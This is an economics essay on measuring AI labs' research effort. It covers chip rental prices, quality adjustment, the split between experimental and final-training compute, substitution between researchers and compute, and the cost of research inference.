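Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Fewer bits make calculations faster but less exact. Training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while a finished model can often run well enough with 4-bit numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 or H200 at 16 or 8 bits. It also supports 4-bit numbers, which the older chips don't support directly, and processes them about 4.5 times as fast as the older chips process 8-bit numbers.

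Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, can matter as much as calculating speed, because generating text one token at a time often leaves the processors idle until data arrives. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but it has 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth instead of 3.35, and the B200 has about 8.

Suppose a lab rented H200s in early March 2026 and B200s on 7 September, paying the Ornn price each time. Tunguz puts the March price gap between the two chips at $0.28, so an H200 cost about $2.03 an hour.

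| What the lab needs | Change in price from H200 in March to B200 in September |
|---|---|
| An hour of a chip | +233% |
| A calculation at 16 or 8 bits | +46% |
| A given amount of memory bandwidth | +100% |
| A calculation at the lowest precision each chip supports (8 bits, then 4) | −27% |

The cost of computation therefore rose even after allowing for the better chip, unless the lab could switch to 4-bit numbers. Because 4-bit calculations are less exact, the last row shows a real saving only for work that is just as good at the lower precision. A lab that was already renting B200s in March got no benefit from switching chips, and its cost rose by 192 percent on every measure.

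The result here also depends on the dates and the source. Early March may have been an unusually low point for the B200, since the 192 percent rise from then is much larger than the 120 percent rise reported since January. The SemiAnalysis composites ​show a fall instead, with a lab that moved from H100s in October 2025 to B200s in April 2026 paying 43 percent less per 16-bit calculation.

Performance on real workloads is a better test of a chip than its specifications, but good public comparisons are hard to find. Temple 8, an investment newsletter, gives about 12,305 tokens per second for a B200 using 4-bit numbers and about 3,000 for an H100. That 4.1-fold gain comes from both a better chip and lower precision, so it would be wrong to apply it to training or to work that needs 8 bits.

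The Ornn prices for September suggest that renters were paying largely for memory. The H200 cost 39 percent more than the H100. It calculates no faster, but it has more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth. Per terabyte per second of bandwidth, an hour cost $0.98 on the H100, $0.95 on the H200 and $0.84 on the B200. Per unit of 16-bit speed, the H200 cost over 50 percent more than the B200. An index based only on calculations would make the H200 look like a badly overpriced H100, even though many customers had good reason to pay more for it.

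Statisticians often adjust for quality by comparing two products while both are on sale and treating the price gap as the difference in quality. By this method, one B200-hour equalled 1.14 H200-hours in early March and 1.48 in September. If a lab replaced all its H200s with the same number of B200s, its compute would rise by 14 percent or 48 percent under this method, depending on the month used. The increase would be about 128 percent if measured by 16-bit speed and 67 percent if measured by bandwidth. The most useful adjustment would use the lab's own records of how fast its usual experiments run on each chip.

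### A trial price index for AI services

Another approach measures the price of what AI can do, rather than the price of chips. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose such an index in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Their index covers AI capital services, the use of AI systems that firms rent from someone else. They object to the standard statistical method, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price, because progress in AI often comes in jumps that no fixed list of features captures.

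The trial index takes the per-token price developers charged for each of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and divides it by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unadjusted price falls by 24.5 percent a year and the adjusted price by 38.5 percent. Both estimates are rough. The 95 percent interval for the adjusted price's annual fall is 14 to 56 percent.

Dividing by the capability score is questionable because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15 percent more capable. If Epoch AI had set the scale so that they scored 30 and 50, GPT-5 would count as 67 percent more capable, and the price would appear to fall much faster. The adjustment also looks too large given the draft's figures. A gain of 15 points a year from a score of 130 is a log change of 0.11, but the two price trends differ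 by 0.21.

Even a better version of the index would be the wrong deflator for a lab's experimental compute. Tokens get cheaper and models get better partly because algorithms improve, so deflating with the index would count some discoveries as inputs, as the BEA's productivity adjustment does. The index measures how quickly AI is becoming cheaper for the rest of the economy, which is what Bontadini and colleagues set out to estimate.

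### What an hour costs on a chip the lab owns

A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, but each hour still has a cost. Economists call this the user cost of capital. It includes the return the money could have earned elsewhere, the wear on the chip and the loss in its resale value:

user cost per hour = chip price × (financing rate + wear + expected yearly fall in price) ÷ 8,760

The last number is the hours in a year. For a $30,000 chip, about the price of a refurbished H100, with financing at 10 percent and wear at 10 percent, the result depends heavily on the expected fall in price:

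| Expected change in chip price over the year | User cost per hour, before power |
|---|---|
| 30% fall | $1.71 |
| 5% fall | $0.86 |
| 10% rise | $0.34 |

(Bontadini and colleagues subtract the rate of price decline in their main equation, which would give the first chip a negative cost of $0.34 an hour. The version in their footnote has the correct sign.)

Power adds relatively little to the cost. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power comes to 11 cents an hour. Hashrate Index similarly concludes that cheap power improves the margin of an owner who rents out chips by only three or four percentage points. Idle time adds more, since a chip that works 80 percent of the time costs $2.14 per working hour in the first case instead of $1.71.

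Nobody can observe the expected fall in price, and experts disagree about it. Before the shortage, analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of chips over six years. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on share prices falling, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way. Spreading $30,000 evenly over six years gives an accounting cost of $0.57 an hour, compared with $1.14 over three years. Neither figure includes financing or changes with the resale value. A research budget built from depreciation charges can therefore change because of an accounting decision, even if the chips stay the same.

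A shortage can lower the user cost while raising rents. Suppose that before 2026 owners expected chip prices to fall by 30 percent, and that prices then rose to $40,000 and owners expected a fall of only 5 percent. The user cost would drop from $1.71 to $1.14 an hour. Bontadini and colleagues argue that rents and purchase prices fall at the same rate in a competitive market if the required return and the rate of wear stay constant. Expectations about future prices must also stay constant, and in 2026 they probably didn't.

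If a lab could rent its chips to someone else, the market rent is a better measure of what an hour of chip time is worth than the cost recorded in its accounts. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, a $30,000 H100 rented out all year without a break would earn $24,000. Some of that pays for buildings, networks and staff, but in a shortage much of it reflects scarcity. If a lab's accounts put compute at half of research spending, but its chips are worth nearly three times their recorded cost, the lab should give compute a weight of about three quarters.

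### Why a lab's contracts can differ from every index

AI labs get much of their compute through very large contracts that the public indexes barely cover. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four or five years. Labs dominate the longest deals, which are often for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis's public index tracks one-year contracts, which mainly reflect demand from other customers and overflow from the largest ones.

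A lab's price per hour may also cover a different product. Large customers often help choose the storage, networking and other processors in a cluster, and they rent bare machines because their own engineers can run the software. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud and resells it to a lab, adding a margin that outsiders can't see. The Nvidia indexes don't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design.

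The headline rate can also leave out the cost of paying early. Suppose a lab prepays 25 percent of a contract, its financing costs 10 percent a year, and the provider credits the prepayment evenly over the contract. The prepayment raises the true cost by about 1 percent on a one-year contract and 6 percent on a five-year one. SemiAnalysis reports that prepayments above 20 percent used to be unusual for contracts of four years or more but became more common during the shortage.

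Longer contracts aren't always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April, some long contracts on Silicon Data's price curve cost more than renting chips on demand, because customers would pay extra to secure supply. SemiAnalysis found some H100 customers renewing at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although market rents had since fallen a long way and then partly recovered.

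The biggest difference comes from old contracts at old prices. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips on a five-year contract at $2 an hour. The market rent then rises to $3, and the lab adds 20,000 chips at the new price:

| | Before | After | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.20 |
| Average price paid per hour | $2.00 | $2.17 | 1.08 |
| Spending per hour | $200,000 | $260,000 | 1.30 |
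| Market rent per hour | $2.00 | $3.00 | 1.50 |

Dividing spending growth by the growth in the average price paid gives the correct answer, 1.20. Dividing it by the growth in market rent gives 0.87, so the lab would appear to have lost 13 percent of its compute when it had gained 20 percent. If market rents fell while the old contracts stayed expensive, dividing by market rent would instead overstate the growth in compute.

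The market rent is still useful for the weights. If the lab can sublet its chips, as SemiAnalysis reports some renters doing, or would otherwise have to rent more at $3, an extra hour is worth $3 regardless of the price in the old contract. The lab can value its chip-hours at the market rent in both periods, as long as it uses that rent in both the budget and the deflator. Compute spending then rises by a factor of 1.8, from $200,000 to $360,000 an hour, and dividing by the deflator of 1.5 gives 1.20 again.

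A lab can avoid much of the problem by counting its chip-hours, adjusting them for how fast each chip runs the lab's work, and using prices only to set the weights. Outsiders who see only a budget can't do this, so they need to know when the lab signed its contracts as well as current market prices.

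## Experimental compute and how far it can replace researchers

An analyst who knows the price of a chip-hour still has to work out how many chip-hours went to experiments and whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a lab can buy four times as much compute and barely increase the number of useful experiments it runs.

### Which compute counts as experimental

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count both the pretraining and post-training of a released model as its final training run. If a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the base model's training once. Research compute outside the final runs includes synthetic data generation and research inference, though research inference was probably small in the years they studied.

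This boundary depends partly on what a lab decides to release. Suppose a lab spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on training a model it then cancels. The cancelled run is now counted as experimental compute, which rises by 11 percent even though the lab didn't search any more for better algorithms.

Safety research is another borderline case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of its compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of AI research compute, a figure that covers a single week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Leaving out safety work would lower the level of experimental compute slightly, but wouldn't change its growth rate if safety's share stayed constant.

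Denain and Wu estimate the split for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
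| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each company, they match the spending to models released one quarter later, since a lab pays for research some months before a release. They then convert the number of operations in each final run into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on H800s needs 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour plausible for pretraining. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $3.6 million and $16.9 million.

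The article repeats the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges. Each run uses the same utilisation rate and price for every model, so errors in those two numbers don't average out across models. The estimates for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, are even less certain. The main text assumes 5 to 20 percent utilisation for this training, while the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent.

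MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware it owns, so its true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3 percent.

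Measurements from two open projects support the conclusion that final runs use the smaller part of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 8.34 million chip-hours for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, of which development used 82.2 percent. Development's share was 68.5 percent for pretraining and above 91 percent for every stage of post-training. These figures exclude 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip. Denain and Wu's boundary would also put those hours outside the final runs.

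In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues found that final training used less than 4 percent of the compute spent developing Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai. The ratio of total compute to final-run compute was higher for newer kinds of work, at about 40 for the main speech model and about 6.5 for the more conventional language model it was built on.

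Final training compute is a poor guide to the growth of experimental compute. Morrison and an earlier team had estimated that development took about 50 percent of compute for models with simpler training, or one hour for each hour of final training. In the later project, development took 82.2 percent, or 4.6 hours for each hour of final training. Assuming a constant ratio would miss most of the growth in experimental compute between the two projects.

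### Spending, chip-hours and operations

Final runs usually account for a larger share of the operations a lab's chips perform than of its spending. Engineers work hard to keep chips busy during an expensive final run, while experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If utilisation is 30 percent in final runs and 15 percent in everything else, OpenAI's final runs account for 9.6 percent of its spending but about 18 percent of its operations.

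Chips can be idle much of the time, even in well-engineered systems. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, some chips generated attempts at tasks while others updated the model. Morrison and colleagues found that the updating chips were idle about 75 percent of the time, because generation took roughly eight times as long. At Kyutai, debugging and failed runs used almost 14 percent of Moshi's compute.

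Failed runs count towards research effort, and so do idle hours if effort means the inputs a lab buys. Utilisation affects growth in operations only when it changes. If better scheduling raises it from 15 to 20 percent, operations grow by a third without any extra chip-hours. The engineers who improved the scheduling already count as labour, so treating the extra operations as an input would count part of their work twice. Chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed, are therefore a better measure of quantity than operations.

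### How fast experimental compute has grown

Cunningham and colleagues have no yearly series on experimental compute for any lab, so they assume it triples each year, based on the growth of the world's stock of AI chips.

Leading labs have probably expanded their compute faster than the world total, and Epoch AI reports that revenue and investment have let OpenAI and Anthropic do so. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If experiments take a constant share of Anthropic's compute spending, its experimental compute grows fourfold a year at constant prices, 5.6-fold if the price of compute falls by 29 percent, and 2.9-fold if it rises by 38 percent.

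The constant share is a strong assumption for a company that also needs its chips to serve customers. If experiments fell from 40 to 30 percent of compute spending in a year when total compute spending grew fourfold, spending on experiments would grow only threefold. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI expects the top labs to find it harder to outgrow total chip production once they use a much larger share of the world's chips.

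### Operations or frontier-size experiments

Suppose a lab's experimental compute grows fourfold in a year. Its largest models also grow, and a useful experiment now needs three times as much compute. The lab can then run only 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 times as many useful experiments. In natural logs, the growth is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29.

The effect on the index is large. If the lab also doubles its research staff, spends equally on people and compute, and triples its algorithmic efficiency, the results are:

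| Size of a useful experiment | Growth in number of experiments | Growth of effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.06 |
| Doubles | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Triples | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.24 |

Counting raw operations is equivalent to the first row. Deflating the budget gives the same answers if the analyst uses the matching price. For example, if the price of an operation halves but an experiment needs three times as many operations, the price of an experiment rises by 50%.

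Labs can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to full size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, allows for this. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size are informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. But as long as that fraction stays the same, the number of experiments it can run grows no faster than it would at full size. Only better extrapolation would offset the growth of the models.

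There is some evidence that useful experiments are getting larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute requirement doubled each year, as in the middle row. But researchers may have run larger tests because they had more chips, even where smaller ones would have been enough.

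Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for frontier-size models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Improvements that mainly help large models are hard to find with small tests. Labs may also have found such improvements because they were looking for ways to train large models, and they might have found different improvements if their models had stayed the same size.

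The choice of unit also affects forecasts. The return of 1.06 already accounts for experiments needing more compute over time. If training runs stopped growing, useful experiments might stop growing too, and each extra chip-hour would then contribute more to research than it did in the past. A forecaster who measures past effort in frontier-size experiments has to measure future effort the same way, or the higher return of 2.24 will be misleading.

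According to Whitfill and Wu, better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier-size experiments a lab can run, because they make the frontier model and the test models more efficient in the same proportion. But better algorithms can increase the number of AI researchers a lab can run on the same chips. In a loop driven only by software, ideas could therefore multiply while the capacity to test them stayed fixed.

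### How spending shares shift as compute gets cheaper

How much that would slow a lab down depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly the ratio of experiments to researchers responds to their relative price. A common way to represent it is the constant-elasticity function

R = [aE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where R is effort, E experimental compute, L researchers and a sets the importance of compute. Let w be pay and r the price of compute. A lab that buys the cheapest mix chooses a ratio E ÷ L proportional to (w ÷ r)^σ. Multiplying by r ÷ w gives the ratio of spending:

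rE ÷ wL = constant × (w ÷ r)^(σ−1)

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the lab buys more of it. Compute's share of spending rises if σ is above one, because the extra quantity more than offsets the lower relative price, and falls if σ is below one, because it doesn't fully offset it.

Suppose a lab starts with equal spending on researchers and compute, and keeps the same number of researchers while the price of compute relative to their pay falls to a quarter of its old level.

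| σ | Growth of compute | Compute's final share of spending | True growth of effort | Growth with fixed 50/50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35.8 | 90% | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An index that weights log growth by the starting shares misses more than half of the growth in effort when the inputs are good substitutes, and slightly overstates growth when σ is 0.5. A Törnqvist index, which averages the starting and final shares, gives 12.2 in the first row and 1.33 in the third. Chaining the index over shorter periods would bring the first figure closer to 13.7. A lab can therefore measure its past effort from its own accounts without knowing σ, because its spending shares already reflect it. Outsiders need to know σ if they have a share for only one year.

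The value of σ matters even more for forecasting. If σ is 0.5 and spending starts out evenly split between researchers and experimental compute, an unlimited supply of AI researchers can at most double research effort while compute stays fixed. The limit rises to 16-fold if σ is 0.8, and there is no limit if σ is one or more. The same limits apply to a lab that adds compute without adding researchers.

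### Estimating substitution from labs' choices

Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ from the choices of four labs: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Taking logs of the cheapest-mix condition gives an equation that they can fit to data:

ln(E ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and labs respond by doubling compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they quadruple it, σ is 2. Each lab has its own constant, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the estimate.

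A second version counts frontier-size experiments. The price of an experiment is now r multiplied by its size, which grows in proportion to the lab's training compute, T. The equation becomes:

ln(E ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

With raw compute, they estimate σ at 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes. With frontier-size experiments, they estimate it at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportion.

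| Version of the estimate | Raw compute | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row uses only the variation in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers can predict, in case something else, such as better research methods, raised both pay and compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across the checks, but this overstates the similarity for raw compute. Calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above one to slightly below it, and the estimate from 2020 onward is too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

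The two versions give different estimates of σ from the same rise in compute's share of spending because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment. Suppose compute goes from 50 to 60 percent of a lab's research spending while its price halves relative to pay. Spending has shifted towards an input that became cheaper, so σ is above one, at about 1.6. If a useful experiment also comes to need six times as much compute over the same period, the price of an experiment triples relative to pay. The share spent on experiments has then risen even though they became more expensive, so σ is about 0.6.

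We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Denain and Wu's split implies that spending on other research compute was about nine times spending on final runs. The two sources probably draw the line between training and research differently, since a training budget can include models that a lab never releases. Assuming a fixed ratio would bias both estimates if the true ratio changed, but not if the error was constant.

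The assumption causes a more serious problem in the second version. If E is always a third of T, the number of frontier-size experiments never changes. Once the equation controls for T, the only variation left to explain is in the number of employees. The estimate near zero then means that, for a given amount of training compute, employment barely responded to the price of compute relative to pay. It provides almost no evidence about how labs trade researchers for experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

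It also weakens one of their arguments against the raw version. They argue that if the raw version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute was almost bound to change σ.

The other inputs are also rough, since the staff counts include people outside research and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The main regressions have only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, and most of the variation comes from a decade in which compute grew at every lab. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, and varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost.

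Whitfill and Wu consider a lab with fixed hardware whose AI systems can fully replace its researchers. Whether the lab's algorithmic efficiency grows explosively depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a return to research above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's share of spending must exceed 1, so a lab that spends half its budget on labour would need a return above 2. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if existing algorithms make new ones so much easier to find that a constant human staff could have produced the explosion without AI researchers.

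### Estimates between the extremes

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimate the weights without using spending data. They collected 151 computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021 and compared each model's improvement over earlier work with its training compute and the skill of its authors. They measured skill with a neural network that predicts citations and journal quality from researchers' records.

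| Task | Response of progress to compute | Response of progress to researchers' skill | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 29% to 31% |
| Locating objects | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 41% to 44% |
| Both together | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 34% to 37% |

The last column is the response to compute divided by the sum of the two responses. If σ were one, a cost-minimising research team would spend this share of its budget on compute. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate σ and find values close to one, though their method relies on an approximation that works best when σ is near one.

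Their compute figures cover the published model, not the experiments that led to it. This affects the weights unless every team's experiments used the same multiple of the final run's compute, and that multiple ranged from 6.5 to 40 within the Moshi project alone. Their compute shares are also much lower than the 63 to 88 percent that the earlier calculations for Anthropic implied. If σ were one and research methods hadn't changed, the share should have stayed constant. Either labs replace researchers with compute more easily than this estimate suggests, or frontier language models need more compute than computer vision did.

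Forecasters still often assume an elasticity of one because it keeps the weights fixed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast, or twice as fast if the lab also doubles its research compute to test the extra ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand compute in this way, and that accounting for it cuts AI's contribution to the company's recent acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. The lower figure excludes acceleration from compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive.

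### Anthropic's correction of outside estimates

In December 2026, Anthropic cast doubt on the training figures that outsiders use for such calculations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could still exceed 10²⁶ operations, since the statement covers only "most" models. Willison (2025) reports a similar earlier correction, in which Anthropic denied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a 10²⁶ model and put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

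The correction has little effect when an analyst splits a known research budget. Lowering the share of final runs from 10 to 5 percent of spending raises experimental compute from 90 to 95 percent, an increase of about 6 percent. The correction matters much more when the analyst infers research compute from training compute, because a training estimate that is twice the true figure also doubles the research estimate.

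The error biases growth rates only if it changes over time. Suppose outside estimates of training compute were accurate two years ago but are now twice the true figure. If training compute appeared to quadruple each year, it actually grew 2.8-fold a year, and the same correction applies to any estimate of experimental compute based on it. The error also understates growth in algorithmic efficiency, because the lab reached the same capability with less compute than outsiders thought. If efficiency appeared to triple each year, it actually grew 4.2-fold a year.

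Both errors lower the estimated return to research. For a lab that doubles its staff each year and spends equally on people and compute, correcting them raises the estimate from 1.06 to 1.67.

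## Counting and pricing the inference compute used for research

Research inference grew from almost nothing to a noticeable part of research compute within months, and the models used for it improved at the same time. An analyst therefore has to decide how to handle an input that barely existed at the start of the year, and whether to count inference from a better model as more input.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

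OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post for a family of models, reports that coding inference's share of the company's research compute rose 100-fold over six months. OpenAI did not publish the share at the start or end of that period. Two months later, Cunningham and colleagues compiled an evidence table that still lists "No data available" for this input.

Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, a 100-fold increase means coding inference started at 1 percent of research compute or less. If it ended at 10 percent, it started at 0.1 percent. The amount of coding inference probably grew faster than its share, because total research compute was growing too. If research compute doubled over the six months, coding inference grew 200-fold.

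In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported usage levels for mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates outside developers pay to use the models through their own software. The 90th percentile was above $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the data cover most coding-agent use.

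These measures grew at different rates:

| Measure of agent use at OpenAI | Period | Growth | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding inference's share of research compute | Six months to July 2026 | 100-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Internal agentic tokens | Six months to July 2026 | 22-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Median output tokens in the research department | November 2025 to June 2026 | 56-fold | 1.8-fold |
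| Median researcher's use at API prices | Late March to mid-August 2026 | About 40-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Agent runtime relative to human labour | June to mid-August 2026 | More than 3-fold | At least 1.6-fold |

The third row comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which found faster growth in research than in any other department. The fourth row relies on Tunguz, who read a starting value of $14 a day from OpenAI's chart.

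The first two rows cover the same six months, yet compute grew at least 4.5 times as much as tokens. Larger models need more compute per token, which could explain part of the gap. The token figure also seems to include teams such as sales and finance, whose use grew more slowly. If research inference averaged 5 percent of research spending, using the 100-fold growth in compute instead of the 22-fold growth in tokens would raise measured effort by about 8 percent.

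### What $600 a day costs the lab

The $600 is a number of tokens multiplied by a selling price, though Fortune (2026) described it as computing costs. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it pays to run this work.

The selling price includes a margin. According to Epoch AI, reports of Anthropic's 2025 finances imply $2.7 billion of inference costs on $4.5 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 40 percent. At the same margin, tokens that sell for $600 would cost OpenAI $360 to produce. The true cost could be lower, since Anthropic's average includes subscriptions and discounts, and customers who pay full API rates may be more profitable.

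Inference use measured in dollars at API prices also changes when people switch models. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, costs twice as much per token as Terra and five times as much as Luna. A researcher who sends the same number of tokens through Sol instead of Terra appears to use twice as much inference. In *Research acceleration*, Willison (2026) describes a chart on which the median stays around $150 to $165 a day from June into July, then rises to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase could come from a higher price per token.

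There is still an argument for using something close to the API price. In Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer says the company uses the same chips interchangeably for model development, internal work and customers. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than capacity. Under these conditions, the shadow price of a chip-hour is above its accounting cost.

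That argument applies equally to experiments, which use the same chips. Suppose a lab spends $30 million on researchers, $60 million on experiments and $10 million on research inference, with all compute valued at cost. Inference's share is 10 percent. If the analyst values only the inference at API prices, which include a 40 percent margin, it rises to $16.7 million and 15.6 percent of the total. Applying the same margin to experiments brings the share back to 11.4 percent, so most of the error comes from valuing the two kinds of compute differently.

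OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of spending that goes to inference, but the estimate requires mean use per researcher and OpenAI gave the median. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 of inference a day and the next four tenths at least $600, so the mean was at least $940. If use follows a log-normal distribution, which is common for data this skewed, the mean is about $3,800. Assuming 250 working days a year and a cost of 60 cents per dollar of list price, these two means imply that inference costs between $0.14 million and $0.57 million a year per researcher.

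Staff at Anthropic cost about $1.3 million each, and pay plausibly makes up 12 to 37 percent of its research spending. Combined, these figures imply that research inference is between 1 and 16 percent of research spending. This range is only a guide because it mixes data from two companies. Cunningham and colleagues could reasonably assume that research inference was negligible in earlier years, but the upper end of this range is no longer negligible. It is still well below the 29 percent that their comparison with reported productivity gains would require.

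### An input that starts near zero

Suppose a lab's research budget stays at $1 billion for a year and no prices change. Spending on research inference rises from $1 million to $100 million, so its quantity grows 100-fold and its share rises from 0.1 to 10 percent. Spending on everything else falls from $999 million to $900 million. The measured change in effort depends enormously on which spending shares serve as weights:

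| Weights | Contribution of inference | Contribution of other inputs | Total change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening shares | +0.5% | −9.9% | −9.5% |
| Closing shares | +58% | −9.0% | +44% |
| Average of the two | +26% | −9.4% | +14% |
| Continuously updated shares | +10% | −9.4% | 0% |

Only the last row is right. The lab has the same budget and faces the same prices, so its total quantity of inputs hasn't changed.

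A Törnqvist index, which averages the opening and closing shares, normally works well but fails here because inference's share stays tiny through most of its growth. The first tenfold increase in inference raises its share from 0.1 to only 1 percent and adds 0.9 percent to effort, while the second raises the share from 1 to 10 percent and adds 9.4 percent. The index gives both increases the same weight, the average share of 5.05 percent.

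Shorter links remove most of this error. If inference grows at a steady rate, its contribution is 11.6 percent with quarterly links and 10.5 percent with monthly ones, close to the correct 10.4 percent. Deflating the budget removes the error completely in this example because every price index shows no change. A Fisher quantity index also gives the correct result. The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas differ by 14 percent here, although the difference barely mattered for the labs in earlier examples.

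The error also affects the estimated return to research. Suppose the budget had tripled, with the same change in shares and still no change in prices. Effort would have tripled, and if algorithmic efficiency had tripled as well, the return would be 1.00, but an annual Törnqvist index would put it at 0.89.

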